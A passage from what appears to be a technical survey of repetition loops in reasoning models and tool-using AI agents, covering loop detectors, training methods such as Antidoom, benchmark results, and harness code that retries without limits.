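where w and b come from the classifier. A score above zero suggests a loop. Scores for single sentences are noisy, so the monitor combines them with the cumulative sum algorithm, or CUSUM, which detects a lasting change in a series of measurements:

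Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

Here r is the average score in traces without loops. If r is −2 and four sentences score −2.5, −1, 0 and 0.5, the sum after each is 0, 1, 3 and 5.5. One odd sentence adds little, and ordinary sentences after it bring the sum back down. The monitor raises an alarm only when the sum stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row. The researchers set the threshold from the highest sums in normal traces.

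In tests on eight models under greedy decoding, this detector went off before 64% to 76% of statement loops, but also in 24% to 34% of traces without a loop. On average, its warnings came 37 to 51 sentences, or roughly 1,300 to 1,900 tokens, before the repetition. Without the requirement of several sentences in a row, it caught 72% to 86% of loops, but the false-alarm rate rose to between 40% and 62%.

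About half the traces in each test contained loops, which makes the monitor look more reliable than it would be in ordinary use. Suppose 100 of 1,000 traces loop, and the monitor has a detection rate of 0.74 and a false-alarm rate of 0.30, both close to the averages for the eight models. It would correctly flag 74 traces and wrongly flag 270 of the other 900, so only about one in five of its 344 alarms would be right.

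| Share of traces that loop | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 71% |
| 10% | 22% |
| 1% | 2% |

False alarms might be rarer on everyday questions, since even the normal traces in this test came from LoopBench problems. The harm they do depends on what the program does next. Adding a short reminder to finish might do little damage, but ending the chain of thought would interrupt many traces that were about to recover. The test measured the warnings but not whether acting on them would rescue answers. Only someone who runs the model can use this method, because it needs the hidden states.

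### Cutting out the repetition

Word Salad Chopper removes repetition after it has begun, then lets the model continue. Xie and colleagues split each trace at its blank lines and call a chunk repetitive if a separate text-comparison model scores it as almost identical in meaning to an earlier one. On GPQA Diamond under greedy decoding, more than 55% of the tokens from each of three R1-Distill models were in repetitive chunks.

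Comparing every chunk with all earlier ones would be too slow while a model runs, so the researchers trained a linear classifier on the hidden state at the blank line after each chunk, using traces from 1,000 questions. When the classifier flags two long chunks or five short ones in a row, the program cuts the trace and adds the sentence "I can find a clearer solution if I focus on the core problem." In most tests the model then gets another 4,000 tokens to finish. The classifier adds at most about 0.4% to the running time.

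In one trace, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B correctly added 6,270 and 3,737 to get 10,007, but its step-by-step addition gave 9,997. It kept returning to the contradiction in slightly different words. The classifier's score, which runs from 0 to 1, was near 0 at chunk 209, 0.00004 at chunk 255 and 1 at chunk 430. This shows only that accumulated repetition changes the hidden states in a way a classifier can detect, though Xie and colleagues describe it as self-awareness.

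The table shows what the method did for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Benchmark | Temperature | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0 | 89.99% | 90.45% | 25% |
| MATH-500 | 0 | 87.60% | 86.80% | 31% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0 | 44.95% | 42.42% | 54% |
| GSM8K | 0.6 | 89.76% | 89.99% | 3% |
| MATH-500 | 0.6 | 90.80% | 90.40% | 11% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.6 | 37.92% | 36.25% | 20% |
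| GPQA Diamond | 0.6 | 43.43% | 43.43% | 14% |

The savings are largest under greedy decoding, which developers advise against. At temperature 0.6, the model often recovers from repetition without help. After repetition began, 82% to 98% of the model's chunks were repetitive under greedy decoding, depending on the benchmark, compared with 14% on AIME 2025 and 22% on MATH-500 at temperature 0.6.

Some cuts therefore remove useful reasoning. When the researchers cut the traces at temperature 0.6 without letting the model continue, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 89.76% to 78.24%, so many of those traces would evidently have reached the right answer. Adding the sentence and the extra tokens brought accuracy back to 89.69%.

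The method saves tokens but yields few additional correct answers, even under greedy decoding, where looping is most severe. The text left after the cut may still contain the confused reasoning that led to the loop. The extra 4,000 tokens may also be too few for a hard problem. Xie and colleagues report that some responses start looping again after the cut. Cutting further back, before the model began repeating the same idea, would help show which explanation is right.

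A simpler option is to discard the whole response and try again. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* notes that a model that loops on a problem in one random draw may not loop in the next. A retry removes the confused text, but the user pays for both attempts, and the model may well loop again if the problem is hard for it.

### Training on the model's own loops

Liquid AI's January 2026 post *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* gives the loop rate of a small reasoning model after each stage of training. The developer measured these rates itself on a set of representative prompts.

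| Stage | Loop rate |
|---|---|
| Mid-training | 15.74% |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces | 14.98% |
| Preference training | 4.32% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.36% |

For the preference training, Liquid AI generated six responses to each prompt, five by sampling and one by greedy decoding. Another language model scored them, and the highest-scoring one became the preferred response. The rejected response was normally the lowest-scoring one, but if any of the six looped, Liquid AI used a looping response instead, regardless of its score. The training made the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. Early in reinforcement learning, Liquid AI also penalized repeated word sequences.

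Training the model to imitate reasoning traces hardly changed the loop rate, but training it on its own responses reduced the rate by about 70%. This fits the criticism by Welleck and colleagues that standard training never corrects the errors a model makes when continuing its own text. The rate fell further during reinforcement learning. The penalty may have caused this, but rewards for correct answers also discourage loops, because a response that never finishes receives no reward for correctness.

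### Training a single token

Preference training on whole responses can penalize the thousands of tokens of good reasoning that may precede a loop. Antidoom, a method Liquid AI published in July 2026, changes only the choice of token where the repetition begins.

Liquid AI collects loops from the model and marks the token that begins the second copy of the repeated text in each loop as rejected. It keeps up to 20 plausible alternatives from the model's ranking at that position as chosen tokens. If "Wait" starts the second copy, for example, the alternatives might include "So" and "Therefore". It then uses fewer examples of the most common rejected tokens, because suppressing words such as "Wait" too strongly would harm the model's reasoning.

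*Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-focused models trained with the same method, gives the loss in full. If z_r is the score of the rejected token and z_c the score of a chosen one, the margin is Δ_c = z_c − z_r. The part of the loss that changes the preference is the average over the chosen tokens of

w_c · log(1 + exp(2 − Δ_c))

The weight w_c is 1 while the rejected token is ahead and falls to 0 as the chosen token's lead grows to 2, so pairs the model has already learned stop affecting the training. The rest of the loss keeps the model close to its earlier state. It penalises any change to other tokens' scores, but lets the scores of the chosen and rejected tokens move by up to 0.5 without penalty.

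In Liquid AI's tests, the loop rate fell from 10.2% to 1.4% for the early LFM2.5-2.6B model and from 22.9% to 1% for Qwen3.5-4B under greedy decoding. For the LFM model, generating the training examples took about an hour on eight GPUs, and the training took one to two hours on one GPU.

Training for too long tended to make the model worse and often created new loops. Liquid AI usually stops when the chosen tokens beat the rejected one in 35% of comparisons. This can be enough because greedy decoding avoids the rejected token if even one alternative is more likely. Even with early stopping, removing the old loops can expose other tokens that start new ones, and Liquid AI recommends further rounds of training on those tokens.

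Scores on reasoning benchmarks also rose. Liquid AI attributes this entirely to the reduction in loops because the training contains no new mathematics or code. If so, the models could already solve some of the problems on which they looped, but they gave the useful step a lower probability than the looping token, as the hard-step account predicts. Training a control model in the same way at randomly chosen positions would test how much of the gain comes from the choice of position.

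After the training, both models scored highest at low temperatures, and their scores fell as the temperature approached 1. Higher temperatures had apparently helped these models mainly by preventing loops, and the drawbacks of higher temperatures became visible once the loops were gone.

### A replication by another developer

The Jais 3 developers applied Antidoom to six models, the largest with 375 billion parameters. They used Liquid AI's prompts and loop detector, then measured the loop rate on 3,061 other prompts at temperatures of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The table shows the average over the three temperatures.

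| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After Antidoom | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 16.5% | 31.1% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 3.7B | 9.1% | 15.9% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 7B | 10.3% | 14.1% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 32B | 4.0% | 6.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 36B | 5.5% | 9.9% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 375B | 3.9% | 5.4% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Average | 8.2% | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

This is good evidence that the method works beyond Liquid AI's models, although these figures also come from the developer. The detector that selected the training examples also measured the result, so it would miss a model that stayed stuck but learned to vary its wording. Still, some of the benefit seems real, because Antidoom raised the 7B model's average on Arabic benchmarks by about two points.

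Fine-tuning increased looping in all six models. About half of the response tokens in the pool of fine-tuning data come from reasoning traces, so the increase is consistent with the suspicion that models learn to loop by imitating such traces. But the data also changed in other ways, and the models had already seen reasoning traces before this stage, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the traces.

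Before Antidoom, the models looped most at the lowest temperature. Afterwards the pattern reversed, with loop rates of 0.1% to 1.6% at temperature 0.1. Near-greedy decoding therefore rarely causes loops once the token that starts the copy is no longer the most likely one.

### Loops during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can discourage loops without a special rule. In *Jais 3*, a response to a mathematics or coding problem earns nothing if it reaches the 16,384-token limit before finishing. For instruction-following tasks, the developers also subtract up to 0.4 for repetition and cap the reward at −0.5 when the repetition is severe. The repetition penalty applies only to the answer, not to the chain of thought, so the further fall in loops after Antidoom may come mainly from looping responses not earning rewards.

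These rewards don't guarantee fewer loops. Phi-4-reasoning-plus had a light round of reinforcement learning and looped about as often as Phi-4-reasoning. One possible obstacle is that the training relies on differences between attempts at the same problem, so if every attempt loops and gets no reward, there is no better attempt to reinforce. Liquid AI's training setup discards groups of attempts that all get the same reward. A separate repetition penalty could help by giving a lower reward to attempts that repeat more.

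A looping attempt also wastes computing time, since it runs until the token limit. Developers therefore need detectors fast enough to check every response during training. *NPG-Muse* (2025) proposes a detector that finds any sequence exceeding a set length and number of repetitions, and suggests using it to design rewards. The detector's running time grows in proportion to the length of the text.

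*ShortOPD* (2026) uses a narrower detector while training pruned models on their own responses. It compares each of the last 512 tokens with the token one to ten places earlier, and flags the response if nearly all of them match. This separates responses that were looping at the length limit from those that were still making progress. It also estimates where the useful part of a looping response ended. The detector would usually miss a repeated sentence of more than ten tokens.

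The training methods above penalize or redirect loops, but they don't make the difficult step easier to learn. Pipis and colleagues suggest adding short hints to a teacher's traces at the places where the student predicts the next token badly. They haven't tested this. If their account is right, the hints should reduce loops at low temperature. They should also shorten responses at high temperature, where the student no longer loops but still writes more because it hasn't learned the step.

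## Recognising and counting repeated actions by agents

An agent stuck in a loop may run the same command repeatedly but explain each step in different words, so a program that only checks the text for repeats would miss the loop. Researchers count such loops by comparing the agent's actions. An action is usually a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments, such as a file name or a search phrase. The result that the tool returns is called an observation.

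Action loops differ from text loops because repeating a call can give an agent new information, while repeating a sentence in a chain of thought gives a model none. For example, an agent may reasonably check again whether a slow job has finished, or rerun a test after editing the code. Agents also take far fewer steps than a chain of thought has tokens, so rules for detecting repeated actions use much lower thresholds than the 20 copies that Pipis and colleagues require.

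### Four rules applied to one log

Suppose a coding agent has taken these 20 steps:

| Steps | Calls | Results |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Runs the tests three times | The same error each time |
| 4–11 | Opens config.py, then settings.py, four times in alternation | The same contents each time |
| 12–14 | Searches for "config file", "configuration file" and "settings file" | Nothing found |
| 15–20 | Checks build 42 six times | 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90%, finished |

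The first three groups of steps are loops, and the build checks are justified. Whether a program agrees depends on its rule.

Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, count a repetitive action when an agent calls the same tool with exactly the same arguments for three or more consecutive turns. Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, look for a sequence of at least three actions that appears at least twice in a trial, even if other actions come in between. In *DeLoop* (2026), an action counts as looping if the agent has made the same call before, with identical arguments, and gets the same observation again. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, compare one group of steps with the next and have a language model judge whether the later group repeats the same action or intent without progress.

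| Steps | Same call three times in a row | Sequence of three appears twice | Same call and same result | Same intent, no progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Loop | Missed | Loop | Loop |
| Alternating files | Missed | Loop | Loop | Loop |
| Reworded searches | Missed | Missed | Missed | Probably a loop |
| Build checks | False alarm | False alarm | No loop | Probably no loop |

Seah and colleagues' rule would never detect the alternation, because the same call never occurs twice in a row. Zenkri and Brock's rule detects it, but only after more than three test runs, because no sequence of three can appear twice before then. Both rules count the build checks, because neither takes results into account.

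Comparing results fixes this without a language model. *DeLoop* describes an agent based on Qwen3-8B that had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server three times but never marked the returned server as visited, so the second and third calls returned the same coordinates as the first and added no information.

Comparing results exactly can also cause errors, though. Test programs often print how long they took, so two runs with the same error can return slightly different text, and the rule would miss the loop unless someone removed the timings first. If the build tool in the example returned only "running", the rule would count sensible checks as a loop. *DeLoop* also labels a whole run as looping if it contains a single repeat, even if the agent only reread one unchanged file.

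A language model can recognise reworded searches, but it is slower and makes mistakes. Bi and colleagues built AgentScope, a system that checks for ten types of failure. In 20 sampled runs, the check for loops took the longest, averaging about 85 seconds, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of candidate groups. When the researchers inserted a known failure into a run, AgentScope identified its type correctly in 42% to 46% of cases. That figure covers all ten types, so its accuracy on loops alone may differ.

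Agents with fewer available actions are also more likely to repeat a sequence by chance. Zenkri and Brock gave GPT-4o a simulated version of the Lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four movable parts. When the model received accurate information about the parts, about 80% of trials contained a loop. But an agent that picked parts at random for 20 steps, the limit in the physical version of the experiment, would also repeat some sequence of three in roughly 80% of trials. The rate alone therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o was stuck. In a coding environment with thousands of possible commands, a sequence of three would almost never repeat by chance.

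*Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) combines several detectors: one for an exact action taken twice in a row, others for repeated patterns, and another for stretches of similar behaviour. The program adapts its message to the kind of evidence. After an exact repeat, it tells the agent that it has used the same action twice, but after a repeated pattern, it says only that this may be a loop.

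### Two models in a joint evaluation

In a January 2026 report, Seah and colleagues describe an exercise by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes. In the cybersecurity part, the UK AI Security Institute, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two open models, called Model E and Model F in the report. The agents had to solve capture-the-flag tasks, in which they search a computer system for a hidden string. The tests used 79 tasks from the Intercode benchmark and 40 harder ones from Cybench. In the baseline runs, each model had ten attempts per task, a temperature of 0.7 and a limit of 2.5 million tokens.

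| Share of samples with | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| The same call three or more times in a row | 28.9% | 12.4% |
| Nearly the same reasoning in consecutive steps | 55.3% | 3.6% |

The report's example of a repeated call is an agent typing "HEAD NORTH" into a command-line session three times. To compare reasoning, the researchers used Jaccard similarity, which divides what two texts have in common by everything that appears in either, and they counted reasoning as stagnant when the similarity was above 75%. In one sample, Model E wrote on two consecutive turns that it was giving up because the system did not respond to its tool calls. Both times it also wrote out a call to the tool for giving up, but the run continued.

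Seah and colleagues attribute Model E's repeated calls to stagnant reasoning, in which the agent repeats the same thought and therefore the same action. For Model F, they describe a failed line of reasoning that turns into repetition and often seems to end in giving up. They did not test either explanation.

Stagnant reasoning can't account for most of Model F's repeated calls. Even if every sample with stagnant reasoning also had repeated calls, another 8.8% of samples would have repeated calls without it, or about seven in ten of the samples with repeated calls. For Model E, at least 26.4% of samples had stagnant reasoning without three identical calls in a row. Because repeated reasoning and repeated actions can each occur without the other, a monitor that checks only one of them will miss loops.

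The gap between the models may also partly reflect how long they kept going. Model E used up its token limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench runs, compared with 19% for Model F, which usually gave up much earlier. A longer run has more chances to include three identical calls, and the published rates don't correct for the number of steps. Doubling the limit barely improved Model E's success rate, so the extra steps were mostly useless.

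A broader measure in the same evaluation subtracts the number of distinct tool messages from the total. It counts alternation and repeats that are far apart, but also justified polling. On Intercode, samples in which Model E had many redundant messages consistently scored much lower. However, more distinct messages don't necessarily mean a higher score. When the researchers raised the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's distinct messages increased by 141.7%, while its average score fell by 39.1%.

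### What happens after three repeats

A loop rate combines how often an agent starts repeating an action with how long it continues. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) isolated the second by starting each test after the repetition had begun. They ran agents based on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-72B in WebArena, a set of simulated websites, and used a program to find runs with repeated actions. They then checked by hand that the agent, not a fault in the website, had caused the repetition.

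The researchers took snapshots of these runs at the third repetition, which they considered more than a person would normally try, and some at the sixth. Each snapshot contains the task, the history and the current page. They gave the same snapshots to other models at temperature 0 and asked each model for its next step.

In one snapshot, an agent is looking for an order from April 2023. It has tried three times to click a link numbered 1492, which does not exist on the page. Its explanations alternate between going to page 2 and going back to page 1, so someone reading only the reasoning might think it was moving between pages.

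OpenAI's o4-mini scored each next step. An agent got the lowest score if it clicked link 1492 again without mentioning the repetition. It got the middle score if it chose another link but its reasoning gave no sign that it had noticed the repetition, since the change might be a coincidence. To get the highest score, it had to take a different action and explicitly acknowledge the repetition, for example by writing that it had repeatedly clicked the same link and nothing had happened.

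The paper gives each model's average score and how often it got the lowest score. If the middle score is worth half the highest, these two figures determine how often each outcome occurred. The table shows the results for nine of the models.

| Model | Repeated the action | Changed it without acknowledging the repetition | Changed it and acknowledged the repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.7% | 5.4% | 71.9% |
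| Qwen2.5-72B | 31.2% | 11.2% | 57.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32.5% | 10.2% | 57.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.3% | 7.4% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 34.5% | 16.6% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.1% | 10.8% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.5% | 12.4% | 44.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43.8% | 6.2% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 59.1% | 2.8% | 38.1% |

Most models changed course in more than half of the snapshots, and when they did, their reasoning usually mentioned the repetition. Still, all but one of the models in the table repeated a useless action in more than 30% of snapshots. Size made little difference among the Qwen models, which repeated the action in 35.1% of snapshots at 7 billion parameters and 31.2% at 72 billion. Pipis and colleagues found a much steeper decline with size when they counted verbatim loops on competition mathematics.

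These rates don't measure how often the models enter loops on their own, because every snapshot starts inside a loop and another model may have written the history. They also cover only the next step, so an agent that switches from link 1492 to another useless link counts as having changed course, although it could return a moment later.

The scoring also doesn't cover an agent that acknowledges the repetition and repeats the action anyway, as GPT-5.4-mini did in text when it kept recommending the same graph-drawing tool. The judge, o4-mini, agreed with human scores about 76% of the time on 160 samples from all parts of the benchmark, so small differences between models mean little. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and their successors may behave differently.

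### A successful query, repeated 254 times

The repeated clicks in *MIRAGE-Bench* were invalid, but an agent can also get stuck repeating a call that works. In *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times*, armincat (2026), an engineer at the software company Funnel, describes a case from October 2026, when GLM-5.2, an open model, was compared with Claude Opus 4.8 in the company's internal data agent. GLM-5.2 executed one successful database query 113 times in one run and 254 times in another.

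In one of these runs, the tool returned only a preview of 20 rows, and the agent repeated the query to get more rows instead of recognising the limit. The database reported success each time, so a program that watched for errors would not have detected a problem. At the model's average of 7.8 seconds per call, 254 calls would take about 33 minutes, excluding database time.

Funnel assigned tasks to the two models at random. GLM-5.2 responded more than twice as fast as Opus on each call, but it made an average of 19 tool calls per task, compared with 11 for Opus, and took 14% longer overall. Random assignment makes these averages easier to compare, but the post is an engineering account rather than a controlled study of loops. It doesn't include the number of tasks or the share that looped, and a few extreme runs can raise an average considerably. The author also reports similar tendencies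 in Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.8 27B, again without loop rates, and attributes part of the problem to the tools and instructions.

### Repetition and failure in agents of 2026

*Stop Going in Circles* (2026) reports loop counts for Jev-1.13.0, an agent model, on three sets of tasks. One of these sets, ALFWorld, consists of household tasks in a simulated home. The paper counts a step as repeated from the third time the agent takes the same action in the same state, whether or not the repeats are consecutive.

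| Tasks | With repeated steps | Failed, among those with repeated steps |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44 of 134 (33%) | 30 of 44 (68%) |
| MapReader | 64 of 100 (64%) | 61 of 64 (95%) |
| Cooking | 51 of 100 (51%) | 44 of 51 (86%) |

Repetition and failure often occur together here, but the counts don't show that one causes the other, since a hard task could lead to both. The agent still completed 14 of the 44 ALFWorld tasks in which it repeated steps. *Stop Going in Circles* therefore treats repetition as a sign that the agent may need help, not as proof that it has failed.

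On a simpler test, the same model had chosen the right tool in all 200 cases when given a user's request and descriptions of two to four tools. Each case involved a single choice, so the test can't show whether an agent will repeat that choice after it has stopped being useful.

Some studies count wasted calls of every kind, which produces much higher figures. *CARE-PO* (2026), which trains agents to make fewer unnecessary calls, had a judge label every call that a 9-billion-parameter model made on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. The judge considered 61.0% of the calls removable. That figure includes irrelevant searches that the agent made only once, so it isn't a loop rate. However, reducing repeated calls was the largest source of savings from the training. *CARE-PO* describes loops at the end of a run as the most harmful kind of redundancy.

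### Loops in failure taxonomies

Most taxonomies of failed runs include repetition. An early one comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025). According to Bi and colleagues, its dataset labels the types of failure in a run but not the steps where they happened, which makes it hard to check when a loop began or whether it led to the failure.

Newer taxonomies divide repetition more finely. *ProcCtrlBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, distinguishes duplicate steps from tool call chains. In a duplicate step, the agent makes a call very similar to an earlier one without any substantive change in the environment. Reopening the same part of a file is an example. A tool call chain is a cycle, such as alternating between two calls. A program can find some duplicate steps by comparing neighbouring calls, but it needs a longer history to find a cycle. *ProcCtrlBench*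 also warns that a long run isn't defective in itself, especially when an agent is debugging a large program.

Bi and colleagues distinguish a step loop from a missed termination, in which an agent keeps going after producing its final answer, much as the Phi-4 models did in text. An agent that keeps verifying a finished task could fit both categories, so two studies may classify the same run differently.

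A taxonomy doesn't by itself show how common loops are. Bi and colleagues built a dataset of 303 failed runs by inserting roughly equal numbers of each type of failure into successful runs. They can use it to test whether a program recognises loops, but the share of loops in it comes from their design and doesn't show how often agents loop in practice.

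## Finding why an agent repeats itself and bounding the repetition

An agent may repeat an action because the program around it keeps prompting it to act, because the tool's replies make another attempt look sensible, or because its own earlier actions make the same action more likely. The logs can look alike in all three cases, but the repairs differ. A retry loop with no limit will continue even with a better model, and clearer error messages won't help if the agent copies its last call regardless of their content.

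### Loops in the program

In *When Agents Do Not Stop* (July 2026), Hou, Wang and colleagues searched the source code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could run without end. Without running the code, their tool, IAL-Scan, traces how model calls, tool calls, retries and handovers between agents lead to one another, and looks for cycles. It reports a cycle that repeats costly steps or keeps adding to the context, unless an effective limit covers it. The tool flagged 74 cases, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects, by reading the code.

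| Pattern | Confirmed failures | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries without a limit | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls without a limit | 16 | 11 |
| Chats between agents without a turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow cycles without an effective limit | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the agent without a limit | 7 | 2 |
| Restarts, delegation or evaluation that feeds back | 5 | 4 |

The top three patterns account for 47 of the 68 failures. In one of the retry loops, the planner of a project called LiteRAG prompts a model for a plan, tries to parse the reply, and prompts again if parsing fails. The code catches the parser's error and discards it, so the next prompt doesn't include any information about what was wrong. The loop has no limit on retries, time or tokens.

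Such a loop can occur even when the model isn't defective. If 95% of replies parse and the attempts are independent, more than 99% of requests finish within two tries, so the developer may never notice that the retries have no limit. The loop runs forever when every reply to an input fails, as might happen if the parser rejects a valid plan because of an unexpected character. The model receives the same request each time, without its earlier attempts or an error message, and a person given only that information would do no better.

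An assistant in NVIDIA's collection of AI blueprints has a similar fault. When the model returns neither a tool call nor usable text, the program adds the instruction "Respond with a real output." and calls the model again. This gives the model at least some feedback, but every failed round makes the context longer, and nothing limits the number of rounds. A chat between two agents can also continue indefinitely if the program waits for a closing phrase that neither agent writes, even though each reply may be a sensible answer to the previous one.

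Common agent frameworks offer limits, such as a maximum number of turns, but the limit has to cover the cycle that repeats. A cap on an inner agent's turns won't end the loop if an outer program keeps restarting that agent.

Hou and colleagues counted code that could loop forever, not runs that did. The 47 projects are only 0.7% of those searched, but IAL-Scan may have missed others. The study also leaves out the more familiar kind of stuck agent, which makes no progress for reasons that can't be seen in the code.

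### When repeating looks reasonable

A tool's reply can justify another attempt. Suppose a call returns only "request failed". The fault may be temporary, such as a busy server, or permanent, such as a wrong address. If the two are equally likely at first, and a temporary fault clears with probability 0.5 at each retry, the chances change as follows:

| Retries that have failed | Chance that the fault is temporary | Chance that the next retry works |
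|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 33% | 17% |
| 2 | 20% | 10% |
| 4 | 6% | 3% |
| 9 | 0.2% | 0.1% |

A first retry is sensible if it takes only a few seconds, but a tenth retry is nearly pointless. If the error message identified the address as wrong, even the first retry would be unnecessary. A vague message can therefore explain a few retries, but forty would need another cause as well.

Other replies can justify repetition for longer. An agent told to check a job until it finishes is still following its instructions on the hundredth check, and if the job has crashed but its status still reads "running", the status gives it no reason to stop. An agent that, like Funnel's data agent, doesn't recognise a preview's row limit may reasonably ask again for the missing rows. But the second identical preview should lead it to suspect a limit, and by the tenth, the tool's reply no longer justifies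 repeating the request.

Zenkri and Brock suggest that an unchanged environment makes repetition worse. When a part of their Lockbox puzzle is blocked and doesn't move, the next observation is the same as the last, so nothing new prompts a different choice. Their May 2026 study tested the effect of randomly false observations. In a simulation, the program reported the opposite of each action's true outcome with probability p, without changing the puzzle itself. GPT-4o made 30 attempts at each of seven values of p, from 0 to 60%.

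The success rate on the puzzle was 23.3% with accurate reports. It peaked at about 66% when 40% of the reports were false, then fell as that share increased. The share of trials containing a loop was about 26% lower with 40% false reports than with accurate ones, then rose as more reports were false. Across the experiment, loops and success had a correlation of −0.69.

One explanation is that a false report interrupts a run of identical observations and so pushes the agent towards another part. The correlation between success and fewer loops supports this less than it seems to, because a successful trial ends early and leaves fewer steps in which a sequence could recur. Success would therefore go with fewer loops even if the loops did no harm. Comparing loop rates over the same number of steps in every trial would remove this effect.

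The idea for the simulation came from an experiment in which OpenAI's o1 directed a robot arm to move the parts of a real Lockbox. With camera images, o1 misjudged the outcome of 21.7% of its actions on average, compared with 4.9% when the program described the exact state. Yet it reached its final success rate of 80% after 11 steps with images and 15 with exact descriptions. Each condition had only ten trials, so the four-step difference could be due to chance.

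The robot experiment also shows that missing information isn't the whole explanation. A simple strategy based on how people solve such puzzles opened the box every time, using only the same precise descriptions and the record of earlier attempts. o1 had both. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4o and o1 are no longer state of the art, so newer models may make better use of the record.

### How a past call affects the next one

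A harness normally adds each call and its result to the context, on the assumption that a model which has read an error will avoid the call that caused it. In August 2026, Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested this assumption by comparing the probability of a call before and after its failure enters the context:

G = log P(call | context before the attempt) − log P(call | context after the failure)

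A positive G means that the record of the failure makes the call less likely. G was negative on average in all six small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) tested with simulated office tools, and in all three that were also tested on repairing short Python programs. Each token of the failed call became about 2.8 times as probable as before. Among four candidate calls, the failed one's share of the probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

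Under greedy decoding, the models repeated the failed call token for token in an average of 19% of cases. The three SmolLM2 models did so in 27% to 43% of cases, Qwen2.5-0.5B did so in 3%, and Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B never did.

To find out what raised the probability, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral reply that acknowledged the call without indicating whether it had worked. On the office tasks, this produced about 83% of the original increase, so most of the effect comes from having the call's text in the context, as with repeated sentences in ordinary text. Shortening the error message to a category name made almost no difference. On the programming tasks, the errors pushed the models slightly away from the failed program, but the program's text in the context had a far larger effect.

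An experiment in *DeLoop* seems to point the other way. The researchers took 300 points at which Qwen3-8B was about to act and sampled its next action eight times from each of two versions of the context. The model repeated its latest completed call in 3.3% of samples when the context included that call and its result, and in 48.8% when both were removed.

The starting points explain much of the difference. Gumaan made the failing calls by introducing errors into correct ones, and no model would have written them under greedy decoding before they appeared in the context. Adding them gave the models something new to copy. Qwen3-8B had chosen its own calls, so removing one returned the model to a context in which it had already chosen that call. A record of a call makes it easier to copy, but can also show that the step is done. The second effect was clearly stronger for Qwen3-8B, perhaps because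 it is larger than Gumaan's models or because many of its calls had succeeded.

Within each model family, Gumaan found a weaker effect in the larger models. A line fitted to all six models reaches zero effect at 37.6 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves that point to anywhere between 20 and 79 billion. Gumaan gives the figure mainly to warn against relying on it.

Models also don't always use the record they have. Qwen3-8B had its full history available but still repeated a call and got the same result in 29.0% of runs on CodeGym, a benchmark of tasks that require many tool calls.

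### Long histories

A model's history can also lead it to make new mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (September 2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigns numbers to five-letter words. Each turn supplied a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100.

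The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the next answer was, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. The compared histories were equally long, so length alone doesn't explain the effect. Larger models coped better with long, correct histories, but even those with more than 200 billion parameters remained vulnerable to histories containing errors. The researchers suggest that training to predict the most likely continuation teaches a model to continue an error-filled history with more errors.

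Qwen3 models in thinking mode did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to solve the task instead of continuing the pattern. The harness also removed their reasoning from earlier turns, and the new reasoning didn't refer to previous answers, so each turn was closer to a fresh calculation.

This experiment measured wrong answers, not repeated actions. To draw a rough link to agents, the researchers read annotated failures from three benchmarks and judged that about 20% of those on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. One annotation describes a shopping agent that endlessly reworded its query and paged through irrelevant results. The researchers did not change the histories of these runs, so the percentages can't show what caused the failures.

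Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (July 2025) describes an agent playing Pokémon with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Once the context had grown well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of forming new plans. The report calls the observation anecdotal and gives no loop rate or comparison with shorter histories. Late stages of the game may also be harder, which could contribute to the repetition.

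Later results show that a shorter context can increase repetition in a recent model, which makes it harder to blame length alone. *DeLoop*, from October 2026, compares three Gemini models on CodeGym with their full history and with a summary of older steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro looped least of the three with the full history, but summarising multiplied its loop rate by 2.9. These tasks are much shorter than a game of Pokémon (Qwen3-8B used about 24,000 tokens per task), so they don't test what happens beyond 100,000 tokens.

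### Deliberating instead of acting

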